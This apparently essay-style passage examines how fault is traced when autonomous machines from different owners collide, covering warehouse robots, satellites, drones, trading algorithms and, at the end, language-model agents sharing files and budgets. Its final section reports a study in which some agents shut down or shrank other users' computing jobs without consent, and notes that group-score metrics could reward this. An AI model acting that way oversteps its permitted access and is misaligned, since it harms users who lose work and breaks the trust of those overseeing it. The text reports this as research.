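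Reserving one square at a time can still cause a jam. Suppose two robots enter a one-lane aisle from opposite ends and meet in the middle. Each holds the square the other needs next, and neither can release its own until it moves. Engineers call this a deadlock. A traffic manager can prevent it by reserving the whole aisle for one robot while the other waits outside, but this leaves most of the aisle empty. Once two robots are deadlocked, the manager has to cancel one robot's order and send that robot back the way it came.

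*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the latest version of the VDA 5050 specification from the German automotive industry association (VDA), standardizes the messages for this kind of control. The fleet control, VDA's term for the traffic manager, splits each robot's route into two parts. The robot may travel the first part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, is only a plan, which the fleet control can change. The robot must stop where the base ends unless the fleet control extends it. The fleet control cannot take back the base. Because wireless messages can get lost, it must treat every stretch it has released as already driven.

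This makes some faults easy to locate. A robot that drives past the end of its base has not followed its instructions, whereas if two robots collide on a stretch released to both, the fleet control is the first place to look for the fault. But VDA 5050 has no rule for which robot should go first. It leaves priorities and deadlocks to whoever builds the fleet control, and it does not allocate responsibility among operators, integrators and manufacturers. The specification is voluntary and covers robots of different makes under one fleet control, not communication between two fleet controls. Two companies with separate systems in the same building could both follow it and still send their robots into the same aisle.

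Ocado's system did not prevent three robots from colliding at its Erith warehouse on July 16, 2021, and a fire broke out. London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters (Bateman, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, 2021). The brigade initially said the cause was unclear (Logistics Matters, *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC*, 2021). On July 26, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to the collision and said that nobody was hurt and that less than 1 percent of the grid was damaged.

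Ocado did not explain why the robots collided. One may have stopped outside its square, or the central system may have cleared two robots for the same space. Few outsiders had reason to press for an answer, apart from insurers and perhaps Morrisons, a supermarket chain whose online orders the site also handled.

The county fire service and Ocado's insurers did trace an earlier fire, at the company's Andover warehouse in 2019, to a specific cause. An electrical fault at a battery charging unit set a robot's plastic lid alight, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado learned from this what to repair, which is most of what a sole owner needs to know.

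### How two fleets negotiate

A hospital might have delivery robots from one company and cleaning robots from another, each with its own manager. Open-RMF is free software for coordinating such fleets. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how it handles a conflict:

1. Each fleet manager reports its robots' intended routes and times to a shared traffic schedule, and plans around the routes already there.
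2. A robot runs late or meets an obstacle, and the schedule detects that two routes now conflict. It notifies the managers involved.
3. Each manager submits the route it would prefer, and then routes that would accommodate the other fleet.
4. A third-party judge, a program deployed by the company that set up the system, picks a compatible set of routes and tells the managers which ones to follow.

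Suppose a robot from fleet X and one from fleet Y both need a corridor with room for one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who goes first | X's robot arrives after | Y's robot arrives after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 s | 75 s | 115 s |
| Y | 60 s | 45 s | 105 s |

A judge that minimizes total time sends Y first, while one that always favors medicine deliveries might send X first. Open-RMF's *Class Negotiation* describes the judge as replaceable and lists one version that looks for the quickest finish. Whoever chooses the judge therefore sets the building's right-of-way norm, so the owners of both fleets would be wise to agree on one in their contracts.

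The fleets also supply the numbers that the judge compares, so competing owners have a reason to misreport them. If X's manager falsely claimed that waiting would delay its robot's arrival to 80 seconds instead of 60, the second total would rise to 125 and X would go first. A single owner of all the fleets would have no reason to do this.

OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the negotiation is distributed, with each fleet proposing its own routes, because robots differ in how well they can navigate. A central planner that treated them all alike would waste the abilities of the better ones. But the distributed system depends on cooperation. Some fleets let Open-RMF control their robots' paths, and others only let it pause and restart them. A "read only" fleet reports where its robots are but accepts no instructions, so the other fleets have to work around it. OSRF allows at most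 one such fleet in a shared space, because with two or more, avoiding deadlock becomes nearly impossible. The robotaxis on the narrow Austin street were worse off, since they apparently did not even share their plans.

Fleets also compete for places to stop. Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* describes a case where one robot can use either of two chargers while another can use only the second. If each takes the nearest free charger, the flexible robot may block the other. A reservation system with access to both robots' options can send the flexible one to the first charger.

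### What a record of the negotiation would add

Suppose the judge sends Y first and the robots collide in the corridor anyway. If the building kept the messages and the robots' position logs, an investigator could start with the instructions the fleets received. The table gives examples of possible findings.

| What the records show | Who probably fell short |
|---|---|
| X's robot entered before its assigned time | Fleet X |
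| Y's robot was running late, and Y never updated the schedule | Fleet Y |
| Y reported the delay, but no conflict notice went out | Whoever runs the schedule |
| Both robots kept to the routes the judge chose | Whoever deployed the judge |

The assigned routes provide the baseline that the previous section's methods lacked. At the snowy junction, if a record had shown that the westbound vehicle was assigned the first turn, all of the fault would have gone to the northbound one. The record could also show that a fleet had exaggerated its delays, if its robots regularly arrived sooner than its manager had claimed they could. When a Waymo hit a Serve delivery robot in Los Angeles, investigators had no agreed plan to compare with what either machine did.

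A record like this cannot settle every question of fault. X's robot might have entered early to avoid a person who stepped out of a doorway, and only its sensor data would show that. Y's robot might have had time to stop even though the corridor was assigned to it. The assigned turn would be strong evidence in Y's favor but not a complete defense, just as a green light is not a complete defense for a driver.

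### Two rivals' boats in a Navy test

In July 2025, two uncrewed boats from rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided during a U.S. Navy test off California. Reuters, which obtained video, reported that one boat had stalled and officials were trying to fix a software problem when the other struck its starboard side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat, from its appearance, as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea GARC.

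No public investigation has assigned fault. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the cause was software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The person gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea boat under tow sped up and capsized the boat towing it. The error in that accident is easier to identify because someone had mistakenly sent a command that started the engine.

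The Pentagon unit that bought technology for the tests later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris was at fault. Neither party would discuss it, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product. But the pause shows how many parties might share the fault. The builder of the stalled boat, the builder of the moving one, a software supplier and the Navy's own operators could each blame another.

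The collision regulations for ships do not settle fault quickly either. The GARC approached from the Corsair's starboard side, so under the ordinary crossing rule the Corsair would have had to give way. But a vessel that cannot maneuver is exempt, and powered vessels must keep clear of it. Larger vessels must signal that they cannot maneuver, but boats under 12 meters, such as the Corsair, do not have to. The GARC's software would have had to infer the breakdown from the Corsair's lack of movement, unless the people running the test reported it. Even so, a competent lookout would have seen a motionless boat ahead and avoided it whatever the reason, which makes the GARC's side harder to defend.

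### Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast

On August 7, 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. They would change who yields at low altitude. At present, priority among aircraft depends largely on how well each can maneuver, so an airplane must give way to a balloon. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarizes the proposal, a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was:

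- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a standard radio system, or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled areas around busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over one of the most densely populated areas

The drone would need equipment to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the controlled and densely populated areas. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the FAA had considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to use ADS-B Out but decided this would be too expensive for their operators. Instead, the agency planned to define a cheap portable beacon that pilots could carry to keep their priority.

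AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, called the scheme "fraught with ambiguity and operational unrealities." More than 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and cannot install ADS-B Out. Its signals can be unreliable at low altitude, and beacons can fail. Many of the affected aircraft have good reason to fly low. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* mentions medical and firefighting helicopters, power-line crews and crop sprayers, some of which work within 50 feet of structures.

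Ten aviation groups replied jointly in AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025). They wanted crewed aircraft to have priority everywhere and drones to carry equipment that could detect all of them. They also objected that the FAA had not specified the beacons in enough detail, and that the rule might take effect before pilots could buy one.

A more basic problem is that the pilot who has to yield may not know the drone is there. According to an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), the drones would not transmit ADS-B, and the traffic service meant to keep them apart works only between drones. Outside the exceptions, a crop sprayer without a beacon would have to give way to a small drone that its pilot could only spot by eye, while the drone would need no means of detecting the sprayer. The rule can't help the two aircraft avoid a crash if neither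 detects the other, though it can determine who was at fault afterward.

Beacons would bring back the disagreement at the unmarked crossing. Suppose a helicopter pilot switches on a beacon and assumes that drones will yield, but the beacon has failed without warning, so a drone detects no broadcast and keeps its course. Both have applied the rule correctly to the information they have, but they reach opposite conclusions about who should yield. If instead the beacon works but a hill blocks its signal, the helicopter has priority and the drone breaks the rule with no way to detect that it has done so.

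The FAA seems to have recognized part of this problem. It counted about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed the right-of-way proposal. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days and asked, among other things, whether a beacon could warn the pilot when it stops working. Some commenters had said the only workable answer was to require every low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast. A smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the cost.

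NBAA, which represents business aviation, supports position sharing by all aircraft. It argues that drones could then avoid everyone else, which would make new right-of-way rules unnecessary. This is the clearest of the proposed norms because drones would always yield and would have the information they need to do so. However, someone would still have to pay for the equipment, and the system would depend on working beacons.

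The final rule was not out as of December 3, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held it since July 10 and that the legal deadline was December 7. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that the FAA had identified no further steps toward two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. Without such communication, a drone and a helicopter cannot negotiate who goes first the way two warehouse fleets can.

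### Satellites

No treaty specifies which of two satellites must move when their orbits bring them too close. Their operators receive warnings based on tracking data, decide for themselves how much risk justifies using fuel, and often work out by email which satellite will move.

On September 2, 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a SpaceX Starlink satellite. When the two operators exchanged emails on August 28, the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, well below the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 for moving a satellite, and SpaceX did not plan to act. The estimate later rose to about 1 in 600. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing the later messages. ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters about half an orbit before the closest approach, and the satellites passed safely.

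Aeolus had been in orbit for about nine months when SpaceX launched the Starlink satellite, so ESA would have had priority under a first-come, first-served norm. But no such norm binds satellite operators, and SpaceX broke no right-of-way rule by staying on course. ESA's Holger Krag said afterward that SpaceX's refusal to move was useful in one respect, because it made clear who had to react.

Uncertainty about who will move can be as dangerous as a refusal to move. If two satellites are due to meet at the same height and each operator raises its own by 350 meters without telling the other, the satellites are still due to meet. Starlink satellites can now avoid collisions automatically, which spares SpaceX's staff thousands of decisions but leaves other operators unsure whether to move. After a close pass in 2021, the rival operator OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic system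 so that OneWeb could move out of the way. SpaceX told regulators that the risk had never been high enough to require a maneuver.

NASA and SpaceX dealt with this in an agreement that year. Starlink satellites move out of the way, and NASA's stay on course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. The arrangement resembles the rule for give-way and stand-on ships, but it binds only those two parties.

Operators without such an agreement may not even share their plans. In December 2025, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within about 200 meters of a Starlink satellite, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it chose its launch times to avoid known objects, and that the encounter came almost 48 hours after its rocket had released the satellites. This leaves open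 when responsibility passes from the launch company to the satellite's operator. In January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 satellites to an altitude with fewer other objects. This should reduce encounters but does not determine who should move in those that remain.

The main treaty covering satellite collisions is the 1972 Liability Convention. A state that launches an object, or has it launched, is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault. For damage to another state's object in space, it is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for, but the convention doesn't define fault.

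If Aeolus had been destroyed, the claimants would have had to show that SpaceX fell short of some standard of care. The missed messages would have been their best evidence. The United States could have answered that ESA knew about the danger and could have moved Aeolus. Because there was no priority rule, a tribunal would have had to base the standard on what careful operators usually do. A tribunal might never have ruled, because a claims commission's decision under the convention is binding only if both sides agree. No tribunal ruled on fault after a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009.

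The convention does set out how to divide a loss if the wreckage damages a third country's satellite. Once that country has proved fault on either side, it can recover the full amount from either of the first two countries. Those two then share the cost in proportion to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish the proportions.

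## Who answers when trading programs collide?

Unlike satellite operators, who have almost no rules about who goes first, exchanges have exact ones, yet trading programs still collide. An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Most exchanges fill the offer with the best price first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest. Suppose buyers have already bid for 500 contracts at $100. A program that now bids for 10 more at $100 gets nothing until the 500 ahead of it are filled or cancelled. Programs therefore compete for early places in the queue. They also compete for *liquidity*, the supply of standing offers they can trade against without moving the price much. When many programs sell at once, the first ones use up the best offers and the rest have to accept lower prices.

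These rules determine which order trades first, but not whether a trader placed it in good faith. Cancelling an order is legal, and fast programs cancel most of theirs, because a price that made sense a second ago may be a bad one now. But a trader can also post large sell orders slightly above the market price, wait for other programs to lower their prices in response, buy cheaply and then cancel. This is called *spoofing*. In July 2010 Congress banned it by name in US futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens. Legal cancelling and spoofing can look the same in the order book, so the difference depends on the trader's intent.

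### Twenty minutes in May

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to NBC 5. Two federal agencies investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks. Their staff released joint findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

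The joint report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. A large investor then started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the same investor had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts earlier that year.

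| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce what they hold. The price falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
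| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |

High-frequency traders try to hold very little, so they passed their contracts on as quickly as they could. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they bought only about 200 contracts net, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But the sell program treated all their trading as a sign that the market could absorb more. Nine percent of 27,000 is about 2,400 contracts, roughly twelve times what those traders were absorbing. Meanwhile, offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

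The trouble then spread to individual stocks. Many firms' programs stopped automatically because prices were moving too fast, which left few genuine offers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from the shares' price moments before.

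### From a seller to a system to a spoofer

Within days, Reuters had identified the large seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Readers of the regulators' September report disagreed about whether it blamed the firm. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* expressed disappointment that the regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the same report to mean that "there was no one culprit." He described a nervous market with little liquidity, which the sale then sent into shock. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, defended the seller's orders as legitimate and consistent with normal practice.

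Chilton's reading fits the sequence of events better. No rule limited how fast Waddell & Reed could sell, and neither regulator charged it. About 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts were still unsold when the price hit bottom, and the market rose while the program sold them. Each high-frequency trader had a good reason to sell contracts that were losing value. The best argument for faulting Waddell & Reed is that it had handled a similar order far more carefully a few months earlier, so it knew how to.

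Blame shifted in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London, and the 2010 report had not mentioned him. Prosecutors accused him of using a program that kept large sell orders a few price steps above the market, moved them whenever the price moved and cancelled them before they could trade. On the day of the crash, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months in jail he had already served and a year of home confinement.

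Researchers still disagree about how much Sarao contributed. The government argued that his orders had helped create the imbalance behind the crash, though he had switched off his program about five minutes before the low. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who reconstructed the day's order book, concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the crash was not a foreseeable consequence of it. They instead blamed the large sale, which was badly executed in an already fragile market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that one-sided trading was driving market makers away well before the sale began. Menkveld and Yueshen emphasize a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with that of a nearly identical share fund. These explanations overlap, since a fragile market makes any large sale more dangerous, and none establishes an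 agreed percentage of fault for each party.

Of these parties, prosecutors could accuse only Sarao of breaking a rule. They could convict him without measuring how much he contributed to the crash, because spoofing and fraud are crimes whether or not a crash follows. As with the dead tail lamp, breaking the rule does not show that Sarao caused the crash. The rule was also less clear in May 2010 than it looks now, because Congress did not ban spoofing by name until two months later.

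### One missed server

The losses at Knight Capital, a large American stock broker, were much easier to explain. On August 1, 2012, Knight was due to start using new order-routing software on eight servers, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of them. The new software reused a setting that, on the server that was missed, switched on a function Knight had not used since 2003. That function no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

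Other firms' programs had accepted the prices Knight offered, as they were designed to do. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate risk controls.

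To assign fault, nobody had to compare two readings of a rule or ask what another firm should have foreseen. Knight had skipped a second check that would have cost very little, and it bore nearly all of the loss because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

*Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore dispute mentioned earlier, began with a similar oversight, but the mistake cost other people money first. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out the sequence:

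1. On April 13, 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which made about 98 percent of the market-making trades on the exchange. The program lost its feed of prices from other exchanges and stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. By April 19 the order book was nearly empty. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
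3. The trading firm B2C2 had software that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders in the book. With too few orders to work from, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included so that the software would never stop.
4. The two systems made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have brought in about 12.
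5. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had warned on a separate page of risk warnings that it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value," but the courts held that this warning was not part of the contract.

That left the defense of mistake. A contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. The customers had not meant to pay 250 times the market price, but no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The trial judge therefore looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. The judge reasoned that the software was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it could only carry out what Boonen had already decided.

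The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one but extended the period up to the moment of the trade. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and had set out to exploit that. Boonen's conduct did not fit this description. He had lowered the fallback price from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had never seen a real possibility of anyone trading at it. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

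The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded on seeing the trades. Such a trader, in his view, would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he saw no reason to hold people to an obvious error only because computers had made it. The trial judge had already considered a related test, which imagined the two sides meeting on a trading floor, and rejected it as artificial for parties who had chosen to trade by algorithm.

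The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, and it left the loss with the company whose oversight led to the trades. But it depends heavily on the software being deterministic. If B2C2's program had learned its prices from experience, Boonen might have known nothing useful about what it would do in an empty market. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what someone could see from the trades themselves. It would also suit the unmarked crossing, where neither developer anticipated the other's reading of the rule but the cars' records would show when the conflict became obvious.

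Neither approach divides the loss. A court either enforces a contract or sets it aside, so Quoine was liable for all 13 trades. A court applying comparative negligence could have asked whether B2C2 should have built in a check on absurd prices.

### Bots that robbed bots

Unlike Quoine, Ethereum had no written terms when the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, both graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million there in 12 seconds. Ethereum is a blockchain on which people trade ether and other tokens. It records transactions in batches called blocks, and whoever chooses the order within a block can profit from it. *Sandwich bots* do this by buying just before someone else's purchase, which makes that person pay more, and selling just after it. Many of the people affected consider this abuse, but bot owners treat it as a trading strategy.

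Most validators, the computers that approve new blocks, use software called MEV-Boost. Specialized firms put the transactions in order, and a relay passes each block to a validator. The validator is supposed to commit to the block by signing a summary before the relay reveals the contents, so that it cannot rearrange them. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers got around this in April 2023. They placed eight bait transactions to attract sandwich bots. Their validator then signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay revealed the contents without checking those fields, and the brothers replaced the bait with transactions of their own. The bots had already committed to buying tokens that few others wanted. In one example from the trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

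Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy, arguing that they had posed as an honest validator and that changing the bait from a purchase to a sale was a deception. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports a defense lawyer's reply that the bait transactions promised nothing about their order in the block. Blockworks describes another defense argument, that a validator is only code and code cannot pose as honest or dishonest. Some supporters went further, citing the slogan "code is law," meaning that whatever the software allows is allowed. A think tank quoted in DL News' *How the trial of two brothers tests 'code is law' tenet* warned that a conviction might impose "a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators.

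The jury deadlocked in November 2025, and the judge declared a mistrial. DL News reported that jurors had told the judge that some of them had cried and many had not slept. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of every charge and closed the case, so there will be no retrial.

Clarke acquitted the brothers without holding that schemes like theirs are legal. Wire fraud requires a lie that matters, and she found that the false fields had not affected what the relay did. She called Ethereum a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as leaving open whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. She also noted that the brothers, unlike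 Sarao, had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did.

The lawyer Elizabeth Roper took the mistrial as a sign that "code is law" has some validity, according to Baker McKenzie's *Elizabeth Roper Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek* (2025). The argument has little force on a road, where traffic law and the duty of care apply even if a robotaxi's software permits it to squeeze another company's car into stopping. The argument may have more force in orbit, where there are few binding rules.

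### Stopping and undoing

Markets rely heavily on remedies that don't require anyone to decide who was at fault. The clearest success is the five-second pause in 2010, which gave buyers time to return before anyone knew what was wrong. Existing halts for the whole market had not helped, because prices never fell far enough to trigger them. That May, the SEC's chair said the agency was already working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks while it investigated the causes. The resulting rule applied to a stock whose price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

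Exchanges can cancel trades after a crash, but they need a cutoff. In 2010 they set it at a 60 percent price change, and only after the crash. For a share that had been worth $40, they cancelled a sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand. Someone who had bought at $15.90 and resold at $38 could have the purchase cancelled while the resale stood, and end up owing shares. This risk gives traders a reason to stop buying in a crash, when the market needs buyers. The exchanges later proposed clearer criteria, which would let traders know beforehand which trades might be cancelled. Generous cancellation would also have let Knight recover most of its money, weakening the lesson for the firm.

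Halts carry over well to a warehouse, where one traffic manager can stop every robot and a stationary robot is usually safe. They carry over badly to public roads. No one can pause two companies' cars at once, and a stopped car may be the problem, as it was in San Francisco during the power cut. A market also changes during a pause because new buyers arrive, whereas two robotaxis that pause on a narrow street will face each other again afterward. They would need a way to restart differently. If each randomly picked one of ten waiting times and whichever picked the longer one backed up, they would tie only one time in ten, and two rounds would leave a tie one time in a hundred. (The numbers are illustrative.)

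Robots and drones increasingly reserve space before they use it, and a traffic manager can cancel a reservation until a machine acts on it, though nobody can cancel the damage from a collision. VDA 5050 already allows such cancellations for the unreleased part of a route. If two fleets book the same corridor because one of them lost its data feed, the building's operator could void both bookings and start again, provided the fleets had agreed in advance what counts as an obvious error.

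The most useful safeguards to borrow from trading may be limits that apply before an order goes out. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset limits, and it fined Knight for falling short of that rule. A robotaxi company could similarly cap how many of its cars enter a street where one is already stuck, or how many wait for remote help at once. It could do this without a rival's consent or an agreed reading of any right-of-way rule.

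## How is fault traced among language-model agents that share files, budgets and tools?

A stock exchange can cap an order before it goes out because every order passes through known software under known rules. Agents built on language models often share a workspace without such software or rules. They take instructions in ordinary language and act through tools such as a file editor, a command line or a booking site.

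These agents collide in several ways. Two agents edit the same file, and one overwrites the other's work. One agent locks a file so the others can't change it, then stalls and leaves them waiting. A dozen agents exhaust a shared budget before any of them finishes its job. Agents also collide when their users want incompatible things. skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* cites an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one model each had to translate the same Python program into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed.

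Sometimes a group does badly even though an investigator who examined any single agent's choice would find nothing wrong with it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. In some groups every agent received the same random number, and in others each agent received a different one. In two of the models, agents picked each service at nearly the same rate either way, yet the groups with different numbers used the services much better. Like identical cars at a gap, the agents needed some difference between them to split up.

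### "Do not touch files in use"

Suppose two coding agents work in one shared folder for different people, and both have the instruction "do not touch files in use." Agent A takes this to mean files that another program has open at that moment. Agent B takes it to mean files that another agent is partway through changing, open or not. (The example is invented.)

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | B reads the pricing file and starts rewriting it in memory. Nothing marks the file as taken. |
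| 10:05 | A checks whether any program has the file open. None does, so A starts editing. |
| 10:10 | A saves 40 new lines. |
| 10:20 | B saves its own version, based on the 10:00 copy. A's 40 lines are gone. |

Under B's interpretation of the rule, A broke it by editing a file that B was still changing, but under A's interpretation nobody broke it, because the file was closed each time. A's user can still argue that B was careless, since an agent should check whether a file has changed before replacing all of it. B's user can reply that A could have asked who else was working on the file.

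The platform that hosts the folder could have prevented the loss under either reading. If it had refused any save based on an outdated copy, B would have received an error at 10:20 and could have combined the two versions. A lock would also have protected A's work, but if B had locked the file at 10:00 and crashed a minute later, A would have waited until somebody noticed. Locks can expire automatically, but a short expiry can allow overwriting again, while a long one still leaves agents waiting after a crash.

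### A separate agent for each user

The best evidence on agents that serve different people comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compares a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users' requests compete for one resource. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 computing jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), but their shared budget was 100 million.

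The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in teams whose members could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient they had displaced.

| Shared resource | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | What helped the team |
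|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% | Knowing the priority order and dropping the last item |
| Clinic calendar | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% | Instructions to book the same day and act on what other callers report |
| Group order or booking | About half as often as the coordinator | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

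In the last setting, a run succeeded if the final order honored one user's explicit request. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at checkout in only 47 to 67 percent. The failure here was that the message arrived too late. It would be harsh to fault an agent for ignoring a message it had not yet received, though a careful agent might have checked before spending everyone's money.

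Inactive agents were a different problem, seen in larger teams. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

Some agents also interfered with others. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A measure that judges agents only by the group's result could therefore reward an agent for killing a stranger's job. The user who lost the job would judge it by the norm it broke. (A language model decided whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's.)

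### Which agent, and which step?

Developers want to know where a failed run went wrong so they can fix the problem. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*, and most measure progress on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from failed runs. Of these, 58 come from a team that engineers designed by hand and 126 from teams that software assembled. For each log, experts identified the agent that made the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and marked that step.

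*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for its own method, EMFA, and for earlier methods. The simplest method gives a language model the whole log and asks it to identify the culprit. CHIEF, also from 2026, builds a graph of causes from the log. The ReCast scores come from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 124 of the 126 automated logs.

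| Method | Right agent (hand-designed / automated) | Right step (hand-designed / automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% / 29% | 4% / 19% |
| Model reads the whole log | 48% / 60% | 5% / 16% |
| CHIEF | 72% / 69% | 29% / 46% |
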